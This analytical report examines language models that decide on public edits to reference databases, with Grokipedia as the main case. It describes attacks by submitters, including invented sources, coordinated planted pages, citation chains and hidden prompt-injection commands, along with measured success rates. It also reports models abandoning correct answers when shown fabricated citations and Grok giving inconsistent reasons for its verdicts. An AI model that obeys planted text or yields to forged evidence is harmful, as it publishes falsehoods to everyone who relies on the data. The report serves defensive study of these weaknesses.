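# Language model agents as unattended gatekeepers of public reference data

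## What does an unattended gatekeeper do, and where are language models used as one?

Reference data are facts that people and programs look up and take as given, such as a shop's opening hours, the calories in a jar of peanut butter, the university where a researcher works or the year a company was founded. Encyclopedias, maps and databases hold millions of these facts, and many let the public propose changes because few editorial staffs could keep so many entries current. The gatekeeper decides which proposed changes go in. It may be a volunteer, an employee or a simple program with fixed rules. Recently some operators have given part of the job to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text.

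A submission is a proposed change and the evidence its author offers for it. Suppose someone proposes changing a small furniture company's founding year from 1994 to 1987, and links to a page on the company's history and to a local newspaper. The gatekeeper is unattended if it decides and publishes without a person checking each decision first. People may still write its policy, audit a sample of its verdicts and hear appeals, but if the gatekeeper accepts the change, the new date is live before any audit or appeal. A website can also let a program decide changes to opening hours while sending changes of company name to an employee.

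### One submission, step by step

The gatekeeper's work begins when a form arrives, and the submitter has chosen nearly everything on it: the entry, the new value, the explanatory comment, the links, the account and the time of submission. Operators can restrict these choices. OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works and their authors, accepts corrections to an author's profile only from the user who has claimed it or from users with wider editing rights. Google (2025), in a risk assessment for the European Commission, describes a stricter limit on Google Maps, where nobody may edit the phone numbers and addresses of places like voting sites.

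Next a program fetches the two links. The submitter picked both pages and may have written one of them, since a website costs very little to set up. Whoever runs the server can show the gatekeeper's program different text from what ordinary visitors see, or change the page after the decision. The submitter does not control the newspaper's page, but will have linked pages that agree with the submission and left out other pages that mention the company.

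Some gatekeepers stop there, and others search the web for more evidence. The search is the only step that brings in evidence the submitter did not select, though the submitter still has some influence because the search terms come from the claim. The submitter could also plant pages for the search to find. A planted page about a famous company would be one among thousands, but there might be only five pages about a small furniture maker, and a determined submitter could have written two of them.

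The model then receives one long text containing the operator's policy (say, that a date needs two independent sources), the submission and the contents of the fetched pages, and it produces a verdict, often with reasons. The operator wrote the policy, but much of the rest came from the submitter or from pages the submitter chose. The model normally has no way to telephone the company or visit an archive, so it compares texts with other texts. It can establish that two pages support an opening date of 1987, but not that the company actually opened then. Most of the trouble with these systems comes from this limitation.

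Finally, software writes the new value into the entry and logs the change. The submitter has the least control at this step. OpenAlex stores the submitter's identity with every correction, and Google's *Maps user-generated content policy* warns contributors that other sources may overwrite an edit after approval. A log makes a bad change easy to undo if somebody notices it.

### How the task differs from answering a question

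A person who asks a chatbot when the furniture company began usually wants the right answer and doesn't control which pages the chatbot finds, but a submitter chooses the claim, the evidence and when to send them. A dishonest submitter can search thousands of entries for the one where a false date is hardest to check, and wait to submit it until the supporting pages are ready. So a model's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well it will work as a gatekeeper.

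The submitter can also try again. In most cases, Google tells Maps contributors what it rejected, why, and what they can do next, and they may be able to edit the content and repost it. If a false submission has a 5% chance of getting through and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. The same model tends to give the same result on the same text, which lowers the chance of success, but a submitter can raise it by using the stated reasons to fix the problems identified. VulDB, a database of software vulnerabilities, gives submitters only the official reason for a rejection, and its *Submission Policy* says that those who keep sending weak submissions may have later ones limited. Giving fewer details also leaves honest contributors with less information for fixing their mistakes.

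A wrong date in a reference work spreads further than a chatbot's wrong answer in one conversation, because it reaches every reader and every program that copies the entry. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) presents the database as "built for agents, scripts, and spreadsheets", and corrections to authors' affiliations pass into its data feed the next night. OpenAlex notes that AI agents can also file some of those corrections, so software can both propose a fact and later rely on it.

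Someone who wants the false date published has four main routes. They can fabricate a source, by inventing a document, author, study or website or by citing something that does not exist. They can use a laundered source, which is a real publication that repeats the false claim and so hides where it came from. They can exploit domain reputation, by getting the claim onto a website that the gatekeeper trusts regardless of what the particular page says. They can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in the evidence that the model may obey as an instruction, such as a hidden command to approve the change.

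### Two kinds of error

A gatekeeper makes a false acceptance when it lets in a wrong change and a false rejection when it turns away a right one. Suppose it scores each submission on how well supported the change looks, and publishes everything at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong changes through but rejects more right ones. For example, if the policy on founding dates requires three independent sources instead of two, a forger has more work to do, but a true date that survives only in one newspaper notice and one trade directory is rejected. Better evidence or better judgement can reduce both errors at once.

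The food-tracking app Foodnoms ran into the second problem with a program much simpler than a language model. Foodnoms' *AI-Assisted Moderation* describes eight automatic checks that a user's submission had to pass for instant approval. One check compared the submission's nutrient values with the spread of values across the whole database, which can catch a misplaced decimal point. But oils, nut butters and protein powders have extreme values, so the check kept stopping correct entries. These went to human moderators, whose backlog was so large that foods that failed the checks often never got into the database.

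How much each kind of error matters depends on how many submissions are wrong. In tests by OpenAlex, about half of the corrections that users submitted were wrong. If half of 1,000 submissions are wrong, a gatekeeper that misjudges 10% of right submissions and 10% of wrong ones publishes 450 right changes and 50 wrong ones, so a tenth of what it adds is false. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same gatekeeper publishes 855 right changes and 5 wrong ones, and rejects 95 right ones. Its accuracy is 90% both times, so that figure doesn't show whether the main damage is false entries, as in the first case, or lost corrections, as in the second.

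### Google Maps

Google Maps is probably the largest relevant deployment. Google automatically assesses every user edit before publishing it, and gives priority to edits from a business's owner or manager. *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that users suggested 80 million updates to opening hours, contact details and similar information in 2025, and that Google blocked 79 million "inaccurate or unverified edits" that year.

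The two figures must count different things, and Google does not explain how they relate. If they counted the same edits, Google would have rejected 79 out of 80 and published only about one million in 2025, compared with 94 million place edits from users in 2024.

The language model has a narrower role in this than readers might infer from the totals. Leader (2025), in *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, describes a model that Google trained with the help of Gemini, its family of language models, to spot suspicious changes to business profiles. It would flag a café that suddenly becomes a plumber, but not one that adjusts its name. The background was a fraud in which impostors posed as real locksmiths, took over unclaimed profiles and overcharged customers; Google removed more than 10,000 listings. Since April 2026, Gemini models have also blocked bad edits to place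 names before they go live. Samantaray gives political commentary as an example. Both jobs involve recognising abuse from the edit itself. Neither account describes Gemini weighing two links about a founding date or specifies whether a language model ever gives the final approval to an edit.

European law requires Google to publish the accuracy of its automated moderation. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts the accuracy of automated decisions on Maps at 88% for the first half of 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 92%. Google had people evaluate a random sample of contributions and counted how often the system had made the same decision. Accuracy by language ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian, with English at 93%. Confidence intervals this wide suggest samples of somewhat more than a hundred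 decisions.

The figure is less informative than it looks because it pools reviews, photos and factual edits, and Google does not split the errors into false acceptances and false rejections. If 12% of all contributions were bad, a system that published everything would also score 88%. The method also treats the human evaluation as the truth, so publishing a forgery that gets past both the program and the evaluator counts as a correct decision.

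Google also does not disclose what share of edits a person sees. In the same six months it took 42.9 million actions on Maps content in the EU after automated detection and about 0.39 million after other detection. Automation therefore found 99% of the cases, but Google does not say how many it also decided. The automated models remove some content themselves and flag the rest for trained staff, of whom Google has thousands. Since April 2026, active, verified owners also get an email that lets them review important edits to their profile before publication. This check does nothing for a place without an active owner, the kind of profile the false locksmiths targeted.

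When Google doubts an edit, it mostly leans towards rejection, and it may reject an edit only because it cannot verify it. Under Google's *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions*, a contributor can appeal a removal once, and the appeal fails if Google cannot confirm that the edit is accurate. Google acknowledges in its own risk assessment that some risk of over-moderation remains. Leaning towards rejection seems defensible for a map, since an outdated phone number usually does less harm than a scammer's.

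### Other databases

Foodnoms has used a language model to help review submissions since January 2025. One assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks each submission in context, so it can treat a high protein value as plausible for a protein powder. Another merges conflicting submissions about the same food. The model marks each field as changed, doubtful or rejected, and a moderator decides. Foodnoms says it kept moderators in charge because the model still made occasional mistakes. In the first weeks, moderators updated 2,655 foods from 10,346 contributions, with tens of thousands still waiting. The older rule-based checks continued to approve entries unattended, even though the company considers them cruder than the model.

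Foursquare's *How We Built a Self-Calibrating POI Map* describes how the company, which sells data about shops and other places, uses an automated engine to collect proposals and votes from people, data feeds and AI agents. The engine weighs each vote by the voter's record and keeps a separate trust score for each kind of fact, because a shop owner is reliable on opening hours but much less so on the shop's name, which may include advertising slogans. When only two voters have reported a closure, the engine moves its estimate towards the general closure rate, because most businesses are open. The language model, Reprompt, searches an index of 10 million websites and must find several sources that agree before it proposes an edit. It started at the lowest trust level and is now at level 3 of 10; Foursquare puts its accuracy at 97%. Ambiguous cases go to human contributors. Many decisions are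 unattended, but no single model makes them, so a submitter who fools Reprompt gains only one vote. This offers less protection when the other voters rely on the same evidence. For example, if a false closure notice has spread to several websites, the data feeds may report it too.

OpenAlex has used language models to clean up its own records, a related task in which no outsider chooses the evidence. Models judged which journal records were duplicates, and a second model then looked for concrete evidence that the two journals in each approved pair were different. A separate model rechecked all 12,660 merges involving journals with 50 or more papers.

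The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering automating parts of its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and affected versions to reports of security flaws. Submissions rose 263% from 2020 to 2025, and the backlog passed 27,000 by the end of that period. In 2026 NIST asked the public which of the analysts' tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. It has not committed to automating any particular task.

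Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is the clearest case of handing a disputed fact and its links to one language model and publishing whatever the model decides. None of the operators above describes doing this.

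## What happened when Grokipedia let a model decide on edits?

Readers of Grokipedia can only propose changes, and Grok, the language model that writes the articles, decides which to accept. Musk set up the site as a rival to Wikipedia, which he calls too liberal, but Hadad, Loru and colleagues found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) that nearly every early entry matches a Wikipedia page of the same title. The site publishes logs of Grok's decisions, so outsiders can study this gatekeeper more closely than most, although the logs have turned out to be unreliable.

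### From suggestion to published text

A reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form. According to Hart's (2025) report for The Verge, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, the form has a field for a summary of the proposed change and optional fields for new text and supporting sources. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion, writes a reason and makes any approved change itself. The suggestion is labelled "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and then "implemented" if the change goes in.

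Because sources are optional, Grok sometimes has only an unsupported claim to assess. The software also attaches each suggestion to the exact words the reader highlighted, which caused problems later when those words changed.

Every article has a log of suggested edits, with Grok's decisions and reasons. Hart found the log very hard to use in December 2025. Readers had to scroll through it in a tiny pop-up, could not sort the entries, and could not see where in the article a change had been made. The home page gave a running total of 22,319 approved edits but did not list them.

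### Launch, halt and restart

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Accounts differ on when the public could first suggest changes. Hart writes that nobody could edit the articles at launch and that version 0.2 opened them to suggestions some weeks later. However, Hadad and colleagues found proposals dated from launch day onwards, with a lull of only 104 from 4 to 13 November. They suggest that xAI may have restricted the feature to some contributors after a first trial, or that the site recorded that period's proposals late. The feature was working by mid-November, when PolitiFact (2025) and Gildersleve's *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* (2025) both described it and found its workings unclear.

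Grok ruled on suggestions quickly for about five months, then stopped. In the summer of 2026, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) trace the halt to 24 April. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted the dull and easily checked fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested the same edit, and all of these requests were stuck. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and ruled on none since.

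To check whether the queue had frozen while Grok kept editing, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. They found no change to the main text of any of them.

Grok started work again in late September. On 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that it was rechecking some articles and processing users' suggestions. By 1 October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had released version 0.3. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes a new home page that lists the latest edits and a redesigned live page that shows more of them at once. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) confirms that in November readers could see edit requests and whether Grok had approved them, though in less detail than on Wikipedia. None of these accounts mentions people joining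 the review or counts decisions made since the restart. The edit data below all predate the restart.

### What the edit data show

Hadad and colleagues collected the earliest dataset, to see where contributors put their effort. They queried the site's software interface page by page and obtained 13,116 proposals by 4,506 authors on 4,730 pages, covering 27 October to 24 November 2025. On Wikipedia in the same weeks, the pages that drew the largest share of editors were mostly about people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died. Grokipedia's contributors focused on Musk and his companies, Hitler, Vladimir Putin, Covid-19 and climate change. The researchers warn that this may be because the site was new. If the pattern is typical, though, many of the first submissions to a gatekeeper of this kind will concern the entries where people are most likely to push a view.

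The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University scraped Grokipedia's live feed of edits from October to January. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions. By then Grok was also proposing edits itself, and it accepted two-thirds of them. Its proposals jumped in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. DiResta and Robertson report that the median suggestion in the Tow Center's data got a decision in about three minutes.

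DiResta and Robertson assembled the largest dataset of suggested edits in mid-2026. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, so they typed the 10,000 most common words in its page titles into the search box and collected the pages it returned, which tend to be the most viewed. Of the more than 300,000 pages they collected, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit. Grok's own accounts had made 57.8% of the 225,496 suggestions. Before the halt, Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of the factual edits.

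The two acceptance rates, 70% and 76.5%, are compatible because they cover different sets of suggestions. The Tow Center's figure covers human suggestions of every kind up to January, while the later one covers only factual edits to popular pages and runs to April. The two figures for Grok's share of suggestions are also compatible. More than three-quarters seems to cover the period after the December jump, while 57.8% is an average over the site's whole history, including the first weeks, when Grok made few proposals, and the spring, when its accounts stopped making them.

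Thirteen users made 42.6% of all human requests, nearly 40,000 edits, and one of them submitted more than 8,000. More than half of all contributors made just one suggestion. If Grok accepted, say, 90% of the thirteen users' requests and 65% of everyone else's, the overall rate for people would be about 76%, but a newcomer would have no reason to expect that rate.

DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 suggestions still waiting, but human submissions after April averaged only 216 a week, or a little over 3,000 in fifteen weeks, and Grok submitted none. Either about 10,000 suggestions were already waiting before the halt, or the two figures cover different sets of pages.

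None of these rates measures accuracy. If half of the suggestions were wrong, roughly what OpenAlex found among its users' corrections, a gatekeeper that accepts 70 of every 100 must accept at least 20 wrong ones, since only 50 are right. If 70 were right, the same acceptance rate could come from a perfect gatekeeper or from one that picks at random and lets in 21 wrong changes. Telling these apart requires checking a sample of decisions against the facts, which none of the three studies reports doing. Google at least had people re-judge a random sample of Maps contributions.

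DiResta and Robertson's one argument about quality is that spam cannot explain the halt, because 97% of the suggestions carried the tag "UPDATE_INFORMATION". I would not put much weight on the tag.

 A forged founding date would presumably carry it too.

### The Savage case

In January 2026, Charlie Savage, a reporter at The New York Times, found that his Grokipedia entry described events that had never happened. It said that a writer at the conservative magazine National Review had published an article on 4 August 2020 accusing him of quoting selectively, in a 30 July Times article, from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. Neither article existed, and the plea agreement dates from 19 August. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how he got the entry corrected.

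Savage wrote a blog post listing the inventions. A Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont then offered to run an experiment. She had already sent Grokipedia more than 100 suggestions. She asked Grok to review the post, confirm that it was accurate and make any necessary corrections.

Grok rejected the request as too vague and broader than the section heading she had highlighted. It also objected that Savage had published the post himself and might want to counter criticism: "As a primary source from the subject, it lacks independent verification". It added that no authoritative source confirmed the errors.

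Savage thought this was a reasonable general policy but saw that it left him stuck, because newspapers do not report that a particular article was never written. He looked for something he could document and found a Justice Department press release that dated Clinesmith's plea. Belmont tried again with the press release and the same blog post, this time asking only about the accusation of selective quotation. Grok deleted the passage, now labeling the blog post "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article". Savage kept submitting corrections himself and eventually got most of the other false claims fixed or removed.

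The change of verdict is defensible, because the second request was much more precise and backed the blog post with a government document. Belmont changed both things at once, so there is no way to tell which made the difference. Grok's stated reasons are harder to defend. Savage's authorship counted against the post the first time and in its favour the second. The refusal also cited the lack of another source confirming the errors, while the acceptance cited the lack of an accessible source contradicting Savage. If the same fact can support either verdict, the written reasons give contributors little idea of what Grok will accept next time.

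Hart saw something similar on Musk's own entry. A user asked Grok to verify a quotation linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok rejected the request as unnecessary. It then accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary.

The narrow second request helped Savage because it gave Grok one point it could check against a date. A dishonest submitter can use the same method. A politician who wants to remove a true accusation could highlight a single sentence, point to an apparent conflict of dates and cite his own denial as a second source. Grok accepted an argument of this form from Savage, but Savage was right, so the case doesn't show that Grok would accept a misleading one.

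Correcting the entry meant proving a negative, partly because Grok kept the existing text until somebody disproved it. That makes sense when an editor has already checked the text, but Grok had made this text up. It would have done better to look first for the two articles the entry described. If nobody can find them, the accusation has no support, whatever one thinks of Savage's blog.

### Vandalism and political pushing

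People tried to abuse the system. Hart found repeated requests to greatly understate the Holocaust's death toll, which Grok rejected. Grok also rejected requests to note that Hitler was a painter. Hart counts these requests as abuse, although the claim is true. DiResta and Robertson describe the Tow Center's logs as a mix of genuine corrections, spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically.

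These are only attempts, and the Holocaust requests are evidence in Grok's favour. Showing that Grok accepted a falsehood would require a false statement, a submission that proposed it, an approval and the statement in the published article. None of Hart, CJR, or DiResta and Robertson documents a case with all four. Hart found requests to note the medical benefits of camel urine but does not establish what Grok published as a result. The closest to a proved bad outcome is Musk's biography, where contributors disagreed over the name and pronouns of his transgender daughter. Grok handled their edits one at a time, and although each may have looked acceptable alone, together they left a confusing mixture of both versions on the page.

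Many false submissions may have got through unnoticed. A reporter scrolling through a log will notice crude Holocaust denial, but a wrong founding date with a plausible link looks like the other corrections around it. Finding one means checking the facts behind ordinary approvals. Hart expected to find more abuse if the logs were easier to search.

### Failures without an attacker

The best-documented failures occurred without dishonest submissions. xAI did not announce that reviews had stopped in April, and the form kept accepting suggestions. People with false claims in their biographies had no way to get them removed. In June, one frequent contributor complained that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days. He said that someone he took for an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. The site drew an estimated 6.7 million visits that month, and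 chatbots were citing it as a source.

The halt in edits was hard to confirm. In Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026), *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, a podcast, DiResta recounts that after her article came out, Grok posted on X agreeing that it had accepted no edits since April. She suspected that Grok was drawing on coverage of her own findings. If so, the post was circular reporting and did not independently confirm the halt.

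An earlier failure damaged the record of past decisions. On 14 March, xAI's software seems to have rewritten a large part of the encyclopedia. Many passages that readers had highlighted no longer existed in the same words, so the software could not match old suggestions to the text. It changed those suggestions from accepted to rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". DiResta and Robertson found this by comparing the live site with the Tow Center's archive. For the actress Prunella Scales, the archive has ten approved edits from launch week. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although their contents appear to be in the article.

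So "rejected" in the log can mean that Grok judged a change wrong, or only that the software lost its place. If DiResta and Robertson took their 76.5% from the labels displayed in the summer, that figure understates how often Grok originally approved factual edits. An auditor could not have spotted the problem from the live site alone, and the public feed that the Tow Center had scraped had stopped working by early March.

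Grok also reviewed its own proposals and rejected a third of them. For example, it proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict. A rule about what is important enough to include can work well here, because Grok applies it in review to text it proposed without much regard for the rule.

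Grok may fail to catch factual errors in its own proposals. If it misreads a news story when it proposes a claim, it may misread the story in the same way when it reviews the claim. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned Musk, although the new batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the proposal. OpenAlex's use of a second model looks sounder because that model had the separate task of searching for evidence that the first decision was wrong.

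### What the system did well

Speed is the clearest advantage. A decision in three minutes lets a contributor fix a weak submission right away, whereas Foodnoms, where people made the decisions, had tens of thousands of contributions waiting. The written reasons are also useful, even if they are inconsistent. Savage learned from Grok's refusal that his request was too broad and lacked an independent source, and the second attempt dealt with both objections. The same feedback would also help someone trying to get false data accepted.

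Grokipedia also lets the subjects of its articles directly challenge what it publishes about them. Wikipedia discourages people from editing their own entries because of the conflict of interest. Savage hesitated for that reason, but decided that correcting outright inventions was different, and he got most of them removed within days. DiResta and Robertson criticise Grokipedia's secrecy, but they found many thorough and well-structured articles on it and think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could work well with people involved.

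But these corrections depend on somebody noticing the error and bothering to argue. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read his own entry a year after Grokipedia launched and counted 32 mistakes, although the entry was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Another entry had merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002.

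## Can invented sources get a false claim accepted?

The two articles cited in Savage's Grokipedia entry did not exist, and a search would have found neither. A dishonest submitter can also cite nonexistent articles, publish a page so that the link works, or publish several pages that agree with each other. The more elaborate forgeries take more work but get past more checks.

Suppose the furniture company opened in 1994 and the submitter wants the entry to give 1987. The easiest forgery is a reference to a local trade history that doesn't exist. A program can catch most such references by looking them up. It can check whether the link opens, whether a library catalogue lists the book, and whether an article's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register, leads to an article with the same title. Comparing the titles matters because a forger can attach a real DOI to an invented article.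 Lookup also rejects some genuine sources, because some old trade directories appear in no online catalogue.

An invented page on a working website passes all these tests. The link opens and the page gives 1987, so a model that compares the page with the submission finds a match. To catch the forgery, the gatekeeper has to check something outside the page, such as whether the historical society that supposedly published it exists, how old the website is, or what year the company register gives.

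Three invented pages on three websites would also satisfy a policy that requires two independent sources. Checking them one at a time may reveal nothing, so the gatekeeper has to look for signs of a common origin, like websites registered in the same week, matching phrases, or no archived copy older than the submission. A patient forger can avoid all of these by varying the wording and waiting a year. The company register is harder to get around because outsiders cannot edit it.

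### Citing a book that does not exist

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) tested how seven models respond to references they cannot look up. The models answered exam questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and the experiment kept the questions that each model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then objected, named a textbook that supposedly covered the point, without quoting it, and asked the model to switch to a particular answer. If the model had been right, the user pushed a wrong answer and cited an invented book, such as Hallowell's *Principles of Civil Liability*. If the model had been wrong, the user pushed the right answer and cited a real book, such as LaFave's *Criminal Law*.

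| Model | Gave up a right answer, no book cited | Gave up a right answer, invented book | Corrected a wrong answer, real book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 14% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 81% | 91% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 74% | 86% |

An invented title made OpenAI's two GPT-6 models at least three times as likely to abandon a right answer, although they still kept the right answer in 86% of conversations. The other five models corrected their mistakes more often than the GPT-6 models did, but only because they changed their answers for almost anyone.

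To separate good judgement from general readiness to give way, Basta and colleagues use a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often the model gives way to a user who is right, F is how often it gives way to a user who is wrong, and z converts each share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases scores 0. When users cited books, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.50 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.45, though DeepSeek's 95% interval just includes zero.

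The GPT-6 models probably did not recognise the invented books. When users cited nothing, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.64 and Luna Pro 1.63, slightly better than with citations. If the models had known which books were real, the citations should have helped them tell right users from wrong ones. More likely, they worked out the answers again. A model can do that for a mathematics problem but not for a furniture company's founding year, so the 14% may be too low for obscure facts. Real books appeared only where the user was right, so the experiment cannot show whether the models recognised the books or reworked the answers.

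The researchers then tried an instruction called evidence-gated revision. The model was to re-check its answer if the user insisted, repeated a claim or claimed expertise, but to change it only for an argument or fact that held up on its own. If the user gave no reasons, the model was to ask for them. With this instruction, GPT-6 Luna accepted false claims backed by invented books in 4% of conversations instead of 14%, but it also accepted only 50% of right corrections instead of 67%. In a gatekeeper, this would work much like raising the threshold. The instruction did not help Ministral 3 3B.

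Llama 3.3 70B improved more clearly. It accepted false claims that cited invented books 70% of the time instead of 96%, and still accepted nearly all the valid corrections that cited real books. Its acceptance of false claims from users who merely claimed expertise fell much further, from 97% to 11%. The instruction mentions claimed expertise but not citations, so Llama may have treated a book's title as evidence.

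In a second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents. Software reported whether a customer had passed an identity check, and the policy allowed a change of email address only if the customer had passed. Five of the seven models never broke this rule in 960 conversations each without a valid check, however hard the customer pressed. These included DeepSeek-V3.2, which had accepted nearly every invented textbook. The other two, the smallest Ministral models, made forbidden changes. For citations, it may therefore work better to have ordinary software look up the book and to require the model to reject any reference that the software reports as failing than to tell the model to be careful.

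### Putting up one page

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by staring at screens. Her team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has reviewed, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. She also mentioned it on blogs. Chatbots repeated the false claim despite the clues she had left. She lists them in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*: the university and its city do not exist, the methods section says that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

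When she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the likelier causes and mentioned screens. That makes the demonstration less alarming as a test of medical advice, but a submitter would not need the long conversation. A request to add bixonimania to a list of diseases would name it, and a search for the name would lead straight to the fake studies. Looking up the university would have shown that they were fake.

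Some human readers missed the clues too. Three researchers cited the fake studies in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which gave the invented disease a peer-reviewed source. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that their paper was retracted after the hoax came out.

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, did something similar with one article on his own website. The article, which took him 20 minutes to write, ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

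A reporter at Business Insider then published a page that ranked herself first, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guesses that more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, her page failed because his false claim was already established, not because the chatbot had become more careful. During the same interview, the host searched Google for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping, and the AI Overview repeated another of Germain's pages, about officers he had made up.

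No genuine page described bixonimania or ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, so the chatbots had nothing to compare with the fakes. Many subjects in a large database have almost as little coverage elsewhere.

### Putting up several pages that agree

The most detailed test of planted pages is SearchGEO, which Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. It covered 13 models available in spring 2026. The researchers wrote 44 questions asking for a recommendation, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they invented a product or service for an attacker to promote, such as GlucoBalance Pro for a question about type 2 diabetes supplements.

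Each model answered every question seven times, once with genuine Google results and once with each of six kinds of planted content. That makes 308 cases per model, of which 264 were attacks. The planted pages replaced the first result or the first three, out of at most ten, as if the attacker had already got them to the top. The attack success rate is the share of attacks after which the model recommended the invented product, even if it added a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. No model recommended an invented product when it was given genuine results.

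| Attack | What the attacker changes | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Text that visitors cannot see tells the model to promote the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | Text that visitors cannot see praises the product as if reporting a fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False summary | The summary under the search result promotes the product, but the page does not mention it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
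| Forged authority | One page imitates an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Apparent consensus | Three pages of different kinds agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority plus citation chain | One page imitates an authority, a review cites it, and a forum post cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Pages that looked like ordinary evidence worked far better than hidden text. Overall attack success rates averaged 13.4% and ranged from 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The maker was a poor guide to a model's resistance, since 12.5% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

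In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the model did not recommend the product, but its answer still moved noticeably towards what the attacker wanted. If a gatekeeper accepts claims that score above a threshold, a small shift might be enough to get a claim just below it accepted.

The most resistant models avoided the false claims in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as looking coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, against which only 2 of 264 attacks succeeded, usually searched just once, and Chen and colleagues think it relied on information from its training. That information is useful for password managers, where a model can recognize the established products and ignore a new name, but it would be much less useful for a small company's founding year.

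### How much agreement is worth

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages, using Gemini 3 Flash alone. The apparent-consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged authority two or three times made almost no difference. So the model discounted repetition, as it should, but it treated pages from one attacker as independent sources because they looked different. Placing the pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference.

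Counting copies of one page as independent sources can make an unlikely claim look probable. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and a supporting page is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent page then multiplies the odds by 10. One page raises the chance to about 9% (odds of 10 to 99), two raise it to about 50%, and three raise it to about 91% (odds of 1,000 to 99). Three copies of one page leave it at about 9%, because the second and third would exist whether or not the first was right.

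Even rare forgers make agreement weaker evidence when anyone could have written the pages. Suppose a genuine page turns up for half of true claims and, through honest mistakes, for 5% of false ones, which gives the factor of 10. Suppose also that one false claim in every hundred has a forger behind it, who always plants three pages. Three agreeing pages then accompany 12.5% of true claims (0.5³) and about 1% of false ones, nearly all because of forgery. Together the pages multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 12 instead of 1,000, hardly more than one genuine page would, and the probability that it is true ends up at about 11%.

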